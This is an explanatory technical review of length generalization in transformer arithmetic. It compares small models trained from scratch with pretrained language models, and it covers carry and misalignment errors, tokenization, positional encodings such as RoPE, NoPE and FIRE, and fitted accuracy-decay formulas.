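# Length generalization in arithmetic: transformers trained from scratch compared with pretrained language models

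## The task, the models and the terms

Length generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to solve problems longer than any in its training data. In arithmetic, length means the number of digits in the operands, the numbers being added or multiplied. For example, a model generalizes in length if it trains on sums of numbers with up to ten digits and then correctly adds twenty-digit numbers. This report covers transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Some are small and trained from scratch on arithmetic alone. Others are pretrained large language models, such as GPT-5 or Llama, which their developers first trained on large amounts of general text. Both kinds lose accuracy as numbers get longer. Researchers have found several remedies for the small models, including new ways of encoding position and writing numbers, and have since studied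 whether these also help pretrained models.

Researchers study length generalization in arithmetic partly because developers would like to teach a language model on short, checkable problems and rely on it for longer ones. Long problems with known solutions are scarce, and long solutions are harder for people to check. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of theorem proving, where the supply of examples drops quickly with length. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies a related approach, in which people supervise a model only on easy tasks and then test it on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) connects this approach to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the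 problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because a few lines of code can check a sum of any length. Small transformers take little compute to train, and experimenters control everything in their training data, so researchers often use results from them to predict how language models will behave, though these predictions are reliable only to the extent that the two kinds of model are alike.

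### Adding from the right, writing from the left

The school method for adding 358 and 467 is to line up the numbers by place value and work from right to left. In the units column, 8 + 7 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 5 + 6 plus the carried 1 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 3 + 4 plus the carried 1 is 8. The answer is 825.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) splits addition into two steps: finding the right pair of digits and summing them with the carry. Longer numbers make the right pair harder to find because they contain more wrong digits to pick, but they don't make the summing harder, since there are only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) names the typical error in each step. A misalignment error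 is an answer that would be correct if one operand were shifted sideways, such as answering 358 + 467 with 4047, which is 3580 + 467. A close carry error is carrying when a column comes to 9, or failing to carry when it comes to 10.

Language models ordinarily produce the leading digit of a sum first, but carries move from right to left. This causes difficulty when a carry can pass through many columns, as in 44445 + 55556. Each of the four left columns adds to 9, so it passes on a carry only if it receives one. The units column, 5 + 6 = 11, produces a carry that passes through all the others, and the sum is 100001. If the final 6 were a 4, there would be no carry and the sum would be 99999, which has a different leading digit and one digit fewer. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this in a lemma, which states that an algorithm that outputs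 a sum from the most significant digit down needs access to all the digits of both operands from the first digit it outputs.

With reversed digits, 358 + 467 = 825 becomes 853 + 764 = 528. The first digit of the answer now needs only the 8 and the 7. The next needs the 5, the 6 and the carry. The carry itself does not appear in the output, but one can recover it, since an output of 5 from an 8 and a 7 can only have come from 15. A second lemma from Lee and colleagues says that three inputs are enough at every step: the two digits of the column and the carry from the column before. (Their own format reverses only the answer, 358 + 467 = 528. Other researchers reverse the operands as well.)

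Long carry chains are rare in random sums. Of the hundred pairs of digits, only ten add to 9, so the chance that four given columns in a row all add to 9 is one in ten thousand. A model could do well on long random sums and still be unable to handle a long carry. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore test separately on "hard carry" problems, such as 381 + 619 = 1000, in which the carry runs the whole length of the number.

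### Tokens, attention and position

A transformer receives a number as a sequence of tokens rather than as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these units, which come from a fixed list, and the network works on one vector (a list of numbers) per token. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2 has one token per digit, while GPT-4 and Llama-3 cut a number from the left into groups of three, leaving any remainder as a shorter last group. This grouping can misalign place values. For example, the operand 44445 becomes 444 and 45, but the answer 100001 becomes 100 and 001, so the operand's first token ends at the hundreds column while the answer's ends at the thousands column.

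Output is autoregressive: the model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the problem and on the tokens already produced. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In a direct answer there is no going back, and a wrong first digit stays wrong.

As *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) points out, attention is the only step in each layer that moves information between tokens; the rest of the layer processes each token separately. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of the others, converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. For the hundreds column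 of 358 + 467, the network has to put the weight on the 3 and the 4 rather than on their neighbours. In GPT-style models, or decoders, a causal mask also stops each token from drawing on later ones.

Apart from the mask, nothing in this calculation depends on a token's position. The positional encoding supplies that information. An absolute encoding adds a vector for the token's position (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the token's own vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, built these position vectors from sine waves, partly because this might let the model extrapolate to sequences longer than those in training. Other models learn the position vectors, so they have none for positions beyond the training range. A relative encoding instead uses the distance between two tokens, for example by lowering the attention score as the distance grows.

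Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) is a relative scheme and, according to *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025), the mainstream choice in language models such as Llama and Qwen. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates that point about the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard form, given in *LeRoPE* (2026), pair m rotates by θₘ = b^(−2m/d) per position, where d is the size of the query vector and b is typically 10,000. The first pair (m = 0) rotates by one radian per position, and each later pair rotates more slowly. The dot product of two points depends on their distances from the origin, which rotation doesn't change, and on the angle between them. Rotating a query at position s by sθ and a key at position t by tθ changes that angle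 by (t − s)θ, so their positions affect the attention score only through the offset t − s.

A decoder can also work without any positional encoding (NoPE). The causal mask still provides information about order, because the first token can attend to only one token and the tenth to ten. If an attention step spreads its weight evenly, the first token receives a weight of 1/t at position t, and the network can use that weight to determine t. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of such a network can recover absolute positions and that later layers can turn them into distances. The proof does not establish that training will find weights that do this.

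To add two n-digit numbers written with one token per digit, a model must combine digits that are n + 1 tokens apart. In 358 + 467, for example, the 8 and the 7 are four tokens apart, as are the 5 and the 6, and the 3 and the 4. Training on numbers of up to ten digits covers gaps of up to eleven tokens, but adding twenty-digit numbers involves gaps of twenty-one.

Researchers usually score answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. For 358 + 467, an answer of 835 is marked wrong even though two of its three digits are correct. Exact match is also harder to achieve on longer answers. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently, would get about 82% of twenty-digit answers fully right, but only about 37% of hundred-digit answers. A drop in exact match as numbers get longer therefore does not by itself prove that the model lacks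 a method for long numbers. Yang and colleagues also report the share of correct digits.

### From scratch, fine-tuned, prompted

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Lee and colleagues, for instance, train NanoGPT, a small version of GPT with about 10.6 million weights, on examples of arithmetic. Such a model learns everything it can do with numbers from those examples. Yang and colleagues train much larger networks from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights, each on a single task.

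Fine-tuning takes a model pretrained on a large general corpus and trains it further on examples of the task. Yang and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. An experimenter can introduce a new positional encoding or number format at this stage, but the model starts from weights learned with the old one.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. Bie and colleagues ask only, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other experimenters place a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting), or have the model write out its intermediate steps before the answer (scratchpad or chain of thought). A prompt can change how the numbers are written, for example by reversing their digits, but it cannot change the positional encoding, so remedies for small models that alter this encoding cannot be applied through prompting. Many current systems can also run code.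 When they do, the test no longer measures the network's own arithmetic. Yang and colleagues instruct their models to answer without tools.

### Longer than what?

Some papers use "length generalization" to mean extending a language model's context. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) examines how models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens perform on longer ones. A sum of two 100-digit numbers takes only about 300 tokens, including the answer, at one token per digit, so these long operands fit easily into a 2,048-token context. Zhou and colleagues (2024) make the related point that methods for extending RoPE's context do not necessarily improve length generalization when the model has to learn an algorithm.

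For a model trained from scratch, "longer than in training" has an exact meaning. Kazemnejad and colleagues assign every problem a length, train on problems up to a threshold L, and measure generalization only on longer ones. In most of their experiments L is 20 and the test lengths run to 40. Since the experimenters generate every training example, they can be certain that none is longer than L. But if all training problems are short and begin at the first position, the model never trains on later positions, and it may fail on long sums for that reason alone. In their 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues pack several problems into each training sequence and shift them at random, so that the model trains on every position.

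For a pretrained model, "length generalization" can mean handling numbers longer than any in the fine-tuning data, numbers longer than any in the pretraining corpus's sums, or just long numbers.

The experimenter controls the fine-tuning data and can set an exact limit on the length of the sums, but that limit applies only to the last stage of training. Suppose a language model is fine-tuned on sums of up to eight digits and then solves twelve-digit sums. The pretraining corpus may well have contained twelve-digit sums, and the model may have been able to solve them before fine-tuning. Running the original model on the same test shows whether it could, but not where the ability came from.

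An exact comparison with small models would require knowing the cutoff in the pretraining corpus, meaning the longest sum it contains, and this usually can't be determined. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, and counted how often each number occurs in it. They found that accuracy on a number rises with its frequency in the corpus, and concluded that evaluations that ignore the pretraining data are hard to interpret. As they note, outsiders could not make the same count for GPT-3 because its training data are not public. Even for the Pile, they counted only integers of fewer than seven digits, and they counted individual numbers rather than sums, so their count does not establish the longest sum in the corpus.

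An experiment that gives a language model numbers of up to a hundred digits, as Bie and colleagues do, measures accuracy at each length. Random operands rule out recall of the particular answer, since there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers and a random pair has almost certainly never occurred in any corpus. But the corpus may have contained many other twenty-digit sums, so the length may not be new to the model.

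A result thus counts as length generalization only if the experimenter knows the length of the longest problem in the relevant training data and tests on longer ones. For a model trained from scratch, the relevant data is the whole training set. For a fine-tuned model, it is at least the fine-tuning set, with the original model's score on the same lengths as a baseline, and the claim then covers only what fine-tuning added. For a prompted model, it would have to include the pretraining corpus, any later training data and the examples in the prompt. If the longest training length is unknown, a high score on hundred-digit sums shows that the model can add hundred-digit numbers, but not whether it generalized beyond the lengths in its training data.

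## How accuracy falls with length in small models and in large language models

### From two digits to three

A transformer trained on every possible sum of two-digit numbers can still fail on almost all sums of three-digit numbers. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small GPT-style models on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and tested them on three-digit addition. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) The smallest models have one layer and 16 entries in each token's vector. Every character is a token, and leading zeros keep the format constant, so a training example looks like 49+07=056.

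Missing cases can't explain the failure, because the 10,000 sums already contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry that can occur in a column, however long the numbers are. Shintani points out that a lookup table of these combinations scores 100% on randomly withheld two-digit sums, so withholding random sums is a poor test of generalization.

Shintani's first test changes only the format of the sums, adding a zero in front of each number so that 49 + 7 becomes 049+007=0056. On sums from the training set, a model with learned absolute positions gets 92% right in the two-digit format and 0.08% in the three-digit format. In the training strings, the plus sign is always the third character and the answer always begins at the seventh. In the longer strings, these become the fourth and the ninth, and the answer extends into positions beyond the end of any training string.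 Four other treatments of position, including no encoding, scored at most 0.06% in the three-digit format.

Adding the same 10,000 sums to the training data in three-digit format raised accuracy on that format to 44%, but accuracy on the two-digit format fell to 59%. Accuracy stayed at zero on genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320. From this point on, the experiments do not strictly test length generalization, because the models train on strings as long as the test strings. But Shintani's later experiments reveal further faults that the layout failure had hidden.

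One of these faults concerns the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 add up to 198 at most, so the hundreds digit of every training answer is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column carries. A model can get all its training answers right by treating that digit as a carry flag. Shintani's models did this on three-digit sums, where their raw score for the digit given by the carry flag exceeded their score for the true digit by 99 to 288 points on average. Training on extra examples aimed at this fault made the true digit score higher, but training on an equal number of duplicated old examples did not.

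The models then produced better upper digits but got the lower digits wrong. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, they got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but both lower digits were also right in only 5% of those cases. Examples that taught the upper digits alone barely helped, and those that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most. In two-layer models that had this training, when the upper digits were right, at least 95% of the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit was too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did.

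The share of three-digit sums with every digit right rose at each stage:

| Training data, with each row adding to the last | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sums in three-digit format (1 layer) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Examples aimed at the carry flag (1 layer) | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Lower digits taught with correct upper digits (1 layer) | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
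| The same (2 layers) | 73.3% | 75.3% | 71.6% |
| Examples aimed at the tens digit (2 layers) | 79.7% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

The jump between the second and third rows overstates the effect of one change, because Shintani started the third experiment from a different model whose carrying errors had already been fixed. The matched control in that experiment scored 31% to 42%. In the last experiment, the control scored 66% on sums that carry into the thousands, compared with 82% for the model given the new examples.

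The study tests only one increase in length, on models so small that they don't fully learn their training set. It is good evidence about how the failure begins, but weak evidence about how larger models trained from scratch behave over a wider range of lengths.

### From one digit to a hundred

Large language models lose accuracy much more slowly. Bie and colleagues, a group at Google, generated 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a sum equally long. They gave all 10,000 to seven systems: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The prompt asked for just the answer, and no other wording they tried gave significantly better accuracy. They scored leniently, removing commas and accepting a response if any string of digits in it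 matched the sum exactly, even if the model went on to give a different number.

Accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except the one with code execution, and most systems already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues plot the accuracies without tabulating them, but their error counts allow a rough estimate. They classify 17,971 answers as misalignment or close carry errors, and these two types make up 56% to 92% of each model's mistakes. The six models without code execution therefore got roughly a third to a half of their 60,000 sums wrong.

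Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script, and Python adds integers of this size exactly. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied its result incorrectly.

Bie and colleagues describe their subjects as frontier reasoning models but report no reasoning setting for any of them, so it is unclear how much the other models reasoned before they answered. Asking for just the answer doesn't prevent a model from generating a hidden chain of thought first, which both Gemini models can do. The curves from Bie and colleagues may therefore mix direct answers with answers that followed a hidden calculation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran both Gemini models with thinking enabled, along with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and still found that errors increased with length, so a lack of reasoning can't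 fully explain the decline.

### Slipped columns and wrong carries

Bie and colleagues detect misalignment errors by shifting one operand by up to ten places in either direction, adding again, and comparing the result with the model's answer. They count the answer as misaligned if the first six digits match, unless it repeats one of the operands. For example, if the problem is 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so a wrong answer beginning with 567900 counts. They require only six matching digits because a model that has started wrongly tends to make further mistakes. A random answer would match one of the twenty shifted sums only about 0.002% of the time.

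To identify close carry errors, they read the answer from the left and stop at the first wrong digit. The error counts if that digit is one too large and the column to its right adds up to 9, or if it is one too small and that column adds up to 10. For example, 241 + 355 is 596. An answer of 696 counts because the tens column adds up to 9 and the model carried anyway. For 264 + 345, which is 609, an answer of 509 counts because the tens column adds up to 10 and the model didn't carry. This test is easier to pass by accident, but a wrong digit chosen at random would still satisfy it only about 2% of the time, far too rarely to account for the results.

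The two classes together account for 62.9% of the wrong answers from GPT-5, 87.9% from Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.5% from GPT-4o, 60.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% from Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's mistakes are close carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's are misalignments. Some of the errors outside these classes are runaway answers, which are at least 50% too long and occasionally thousands of digits long. More than a third of GPT-5's mistakes fit neither class, so this account of its failures is incomplete.

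The size of the slip depends on how a model's tokenizer splits numbers. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to read one digit per token, typically misalign by one place, or one token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often misalign by three places, which is also one token.

GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, starting from the left, and it is significantly more accurate when the length of the operands is a multiple of three. At other lengths, each operand ends in a shorter token of one or two digits. Two operands of equal length are still split at the same places, so their groups line up, and the short final token itself seems to lower accuracy. However, Bie and colleagues show only a correlation and don't change the tokenization (others have, and their results belong with the discussion of number formats). Single-digit tokenization doesn't prevent the problem either,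 and the models that use it made more misalignment errors overall.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) offers one explanation for close carry errors. It reports that pretrained models add with a simple heuristic in which, before writing a digit, they account for only one column to its right. That is enough unless the digits in that column add up to 9. Whether there is a carry then depends on columns further right, and in long random numbers there is one in about half of these cases.

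A model that relied on this heuristic would often get long sums wrong. One column in ten has digits that add up to 9, and a model that couldn't look further would get the carry wrong in half of these, or 5% of all columns. It would answer about 36% of 20-digit sums correctly, and fewer than 1% of 100-digit sums. Any model that does clearly better must look more than one column ahead. A model using the heuristic should also have no difficulty with a column such as 6 + 4, which produces a carry regardless of the columns to its right, but should have difficulty with 5 + 4 plus an incoming carry. Bie and colleagues put both in the same class, so their totals can't be used to test this prediction.

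### Are the errors independent?

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carry errors. Suppose a sum contains n close carries, and the language model gets each one wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others. It then gets the whole sum right with probability

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

About 20% of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so their number, n, is about 4 at 20 digits, 15 at 75 digits and 20 at 100 digits. If the error rate on each one, p, is 2%, a value chosen only for illustration, accuracy is 0.98ⁿ, or about 92% at 20 digits, 74% at 75 digits and 67% at 100 digits. The model would thus get about a third of 100-digit sums wrong even if p did not rise with length.

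To test the idea, they take only sums with exactly 15 close carries and discard answers that went wrong in some other way. For each language model, they choose the p that reproduces its error rate on these sums. The formula then predicts that the first error comes after exactly i correct close carries with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed positions are often close to this prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. The fit is worse at the right-hand end, where several models err less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts. These models are more accurate on the lowest-order digits in general.

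The formula also leaves out misalignment, which accounts for most mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it can't produce a curve that rises at every third length. A more basic limitation is that the test holds the number of close carries fixed, so it can show that errors are roughly independent within a sum, but not that p is the same for short and long sums. The percentages above depend on a constant p.

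Experiments suggest that the error rate per digit isn't constant as length grows. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave several language models repetitive tasks of increasing length, with all tools disabled. On addition, accuracy fell to 50% at 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok-4. If every digit had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall exponentially with length, so a model that scored 50% at 344 digits would score 71% at half that length and 25% at twice that length. The measured curves stay higher than this at first and then drop faster. Hou and colleagues reject the exponential for all 19 model-task combinations they examined, including the four for addition.

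They fit the curves instead with

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

where N is the number of digits, β₀ is a basic error rate and α controls how quickly that rate grows with length. Setting α = 1 gives back the exponential. Their fitted values of α run from 1.003 to 1.10, which is enough to bend the curve sharply once N is large. Three other formulas fit about as well, so the data establish that accuracy falls faster than exponentially but not the exact law.

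Hou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that errors at different positions affect one another. But errors that merely cluster in the same sums would have the opposite effect, because more sums would contain no errors for a given error rate. A simpler reading that reconciles the two studies is that errors may be roughly independent within a sum of a given length, while the risk per digit rises as sums get longer. We would expect this if longer numbers make the right digits harder to find but not harder to add, as Zhou, Alon and colleagues argued in 2024. However, Hou and colleagues put ten sums in each prompt, so at 344 digits a single reply contains more than 3,000 digits of answers. Some of the decline may therefore come from the length of the reply rather than the length of the sum.

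Raju and Netrapalli also find that a constant, independent risk per digit fits their data poorly. They suggest that a model's attention leaks slightly onto irrelevant tokens, that the resulting errors add up as the input grows, and that a wrong digit appears once the total passes a threshold. From this they derive

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the number of digits, Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. This is the probability that the sum of q squared random errors stays below the threshold, when each error is drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to c. The noise level is r, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly appear. Accuracy stays near 100% for short sums and falls away when c approaches 1/√r.

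For addition, the formula fits Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 well but fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods at different lengths. When they gave Pro an explicit algorithm to write out step by step, its accuracy followed the formula. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the new prompt also changed how much the model wrote. The proposed attention mechanism is even less certain, because a version of the formula in which the errors grow only with the square root of the length fits about equally well.

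The halfway lengths in these studies differ a great deal. Raju and Netrapalli's formula, with their fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives 50% accuracy at about 20 digits, whereas Hou and colleagues found 79 digits for a model of the same name. The studies used different prompts, with different numbers of sums in each, and neither isolates the cause. A halfway length therefore describes a model under one test, and small differences between models tested in different papers mean little. The commercial systems in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and the measurements don't apply to the stronger models their developers have since released.

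### Comparing the two declines

Shintani's model drops from 92% accuracy to almost zero when the format grows by one digit. In tests by Hou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro loses half its accuracy only over hundreds of digits. This difference does not show that the large model has learned to add and the small one hasn't. The small model has an exact training limit, and its accuracy drops immediately beyond it. A language model's limit is usually unknown, and its corpus presumably contains many short sums, fewer long ones and very few very long ones. Its accuracy would therefore also decline gradually if it had learned each length separately, only as well as its exposure allowed, and did not extrapolate at all.

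The shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish these two explanations, but the errors help. In a misaligned answer, at least six leading digits agree with the correct sum of the shifted numbers, so the model has added correctly, including carries, but has added the wrong digits. This suggests a two-part procedure in which the model can still add a column at lengths where it fails to find the right one. GPT-5's better results at every third length also suggest a procedure, since there is no obvious reason for a corpus to contain more 99-digit sums than 98-digit ones.

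*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures accuracy on much shorter sums at different stages of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy is 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit sums and lower on four-digit and six-digit ones. Among sums of equal length, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the longest run of carries grows, though it should if carrying were the main obstacle.

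This evidence is best explained by language models having partly learned a procedure for addition that becomes less reliable as numbers grow. They may not use the same procedure at every length, given Raju and Netrapalli's result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The length at which a model becomes unreliable may still depend on how often it saw sums of each length in training. A model could align 20-digit numbers better than 80-digit numbers simply because it has trained on more of them. Error patterns alone can't rule that out, so testing it would take an experiment with known lengths of sums in the pretraining data.

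Both kinds of model misalign digits, but to different degrees. Adding a leading zero makes the small model fail on virtually every sum, including those it answers correctly in the original format. The large models misalign digits, usually by one token, in some sums but not in others of the same length. The two kinds of model differ more in their carry errors. In a close carry error, a model that handles most carries correctly is off by one unit in a borderline column. Shintani's models wrote a carry flag where a digit from 0 to 9 belonged, because two-digit addition had required only a carry flag there.

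## Positional encodings built for digits

In longer sums, the two digits of a column are further from each other and from the place where the model writes the answer. For example, 358 + 467 with reversed digits is entered as 853+764=. The model produces the first digit of the answer at the equals sign, where the 8 is seven tokens back and the 7 is three back. At the next step, the 5 and the 6 are also seven and three tokens back, and the same distances work for every column when both numbers have three digits. For n-digit numbers, the distances are 2n + 1 and n. With twenty-digit numbers, the model must look 41 and 20 tokens back, but training on up to ten digits never requires it to look back more than 21.

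Absolute positions also mislead a model, as Shintani's test with an added zero showed. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, note that the simplest way to solve three-digit sums is to pair fixed positions, such as the first and the fifth. A model that does this has no rule for longer sums, where the fourth position holds a digit instead of the plus sign.

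The position vectors beyond the training range have also had no training. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave every vector some training by starting each training sum at a random position, but the models still generalized poorly beyond the 30 digits of the training sums. Presumably they had learned to pair digits at the distances found in short sums, wherever those sums began.

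Some remedies remove or scramble the positions so that a model can't rely on them. Others give the model the place value of each digit.

### Random spaces and random tags

Shen and colleagues first tried making digit positions unpredictable by putting random spaces between the characters. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, to add numbers of two to ten digits and write out each column's addition. Without the random spaces, accuracy was 100% at ten digits and zero at eleven. Given longer numbers, the model left out some digits and wrote ten steps, as it had in training. With the spaces, accuracy at eleven digits rose to 99%, but it was 9% at twelve and zero at thirteen.

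Shen and colleagues also tried replacing the positional encoding with a random tag on each token. The tag is a vector of random numbers that carries no information about order. It distinguishes identical digits, such as the two 5s in 355 + 467, which would otherwise enter the network as the same vector. They drew new tags in every pass through the data so the model couldn't memorize them. With the tags, a model trained from scratch generalized about as far as it did with their best written-out format, which scored 96% at twelve digits and 55% at thirteen. With neither tags nor positional encoding, it did badly on addition.

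Shen and colleagues showed why identical digits matter with a simpler task, writing a number backwards. Removing the positional encoding let both a pretrained GPT-2 and a copy trained from scratch handle numbers about two digits longer. But on numbers with many repeated digits, the copy trained from scratch did badly even at nine digits, while the pretrained model was perfect at sixteen. Shen and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already given the network other ways to tell identical tokens apart. The task involves no arithmetic, so the results bear only on how models find digits.

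### No positional encoding at all

With NoPE, the digits of 358 + 467 receive no position number or bias, so information about their order has to come from the causal mask. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that such models extrapolated better on simple algorithmic tasks than models with the usual encodings. The gain on addition was modest, and Zhou and colleagues (2024) put the extension at 1.125 times the training length.

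NoPE also needs more than one layer. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer model without positional encodings must give the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. At the equals sign, the model can attend to every earlier token, and in the first layer each token's vector depends only on which symbol it is, so the order of the earlier tokens has no effect. The sums 358 + 467 and 385 + 467 contain the same symbols, so a one-layer model that writes the units digit first has to begin both answers with the same digit, even though the first answer ends in 5 and the second in 2. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a model can reach at most 6.2% accuracy on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums. A second layer avoids this problem because the causal mask makes the first layer's outputs at earlier tokens depend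 on order.

Deeper NoPE models have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer models on sums of up to 40 digits, with reversed digits and index hints (markers before each digit that show which digits belong together). Their best NoPE model was visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits, and a more elaborate encoding did much better. Cho and colleagues found that NoPE models without index hints did not generalize well.

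*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, September 2026) renews the case for NoPE. Nevermann and Gros trained eight-layer models to copy ten tokens after a delay, with 15 to 25 tokens between the original and the copy. They tested other distances while keeping the total input length fixed. All the models were accurate at the distances they had trained on. Beyond those distances, NoPE did best, followed by ALiBi, which lowers the attention score by a fixed amount for each token of distance, and then RoPE. Training on a wider range of distances increased how far the models generalized, but less than proportionally.

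Because the input never grew longer, untrained positions can't explain these failures. The models failed because the distances were new, and longer sums are difficult for the same reason. Nevermann and Gros conclude that the role of positional encoding needs rethinking. Their results are a good reason to doubt RoPE and ALiBi, but weak evidence about encodings designed for digits, which they didn't test. Copying also requires no calculation, and they scored each token with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so one mistake could not cause others as it can in a long sum.

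### Randomized positions and FIRE

Randomized positions, which Zhou and colleagues take from Ruoss and colleagues (2023), keep the order of the tokens but not the spacing. For the eight tokens of 853+764=, the method draws eight numbers at random from a much larger range and sorts them, so the tokens might be numbered 3, 9, 14, 20, 21, 38, 45 and 57 instead of 1 to 8. The next training example gets a different set. The range is larger than any test input will need, so a model that trains only on short sums still trains on high position numbers. Fixed distances between tokens stop being useful, because the 8 and the 7 might be 18 positions apart in one example and 60 in another.

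FIRE, from Li and colleagues (2023), is a relative encoding that keeps distances within a fixed range. It adds a bias b to the attention score between the token at position i, which is looking back, and an earlier token at position j:

b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

The model learns the numbers c and L, and f is a small neural network that turns the ratio into a bias. The ratio is the distance to the earlier token divided by the distance to the start of the input, both on a logarithmic scale. The input to f therefore always lies between 0 and 1, however long the sum is.

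In 853+764=, written units first, the units digits are 8 and 7. The equals sign is at position 8, and the 7 is three tokens back, so with c = 1 and a small L, FIRE's ratio is log 4 / log 9, or 0.63. The 8 is seven tokens back, which gives log 8 / log 9, or 0.95. When the two numbers have twenty digits each, the ratios for their units digits are 0.81 and 0.99. The ratios stay between 0 and 1 but change with length, so FIRE alone doesn't mark which digits have the same place value.

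Zhou and colleagues settled on a combination of FIRE, randomized positions, reversed digits and index hints. They trained models with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without index hints, every encoding they tried failed beyond the training range, and FIRE and NoPE did poorly even on 40-digit sums. When models trained on ten digits got eleven-digit sums wrong, they had often summed digits adjacent to the correct ones, which resembles the misalignment errors of large language models.

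The effects of randomized positions and random spaces also depend on the encoding. Randomized positions helped FIRE substantially but made another relative encoding, KerpleLog, much worse. Random spaces helped RoPE and KerpleLog slightly but harmed FIRE and NoPE. A technique that works with another encoding may therefore fail in pretrained models, most of which already use RoPE.

### Success that depends on the random seed

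The 98% figure describes the best run, and other runs with the same setup did far worse. Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and were perfect on sums within the training range. On longer sums their accuracy varied widely, and two scored close to zero at 100 digits. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, describe a range from near perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

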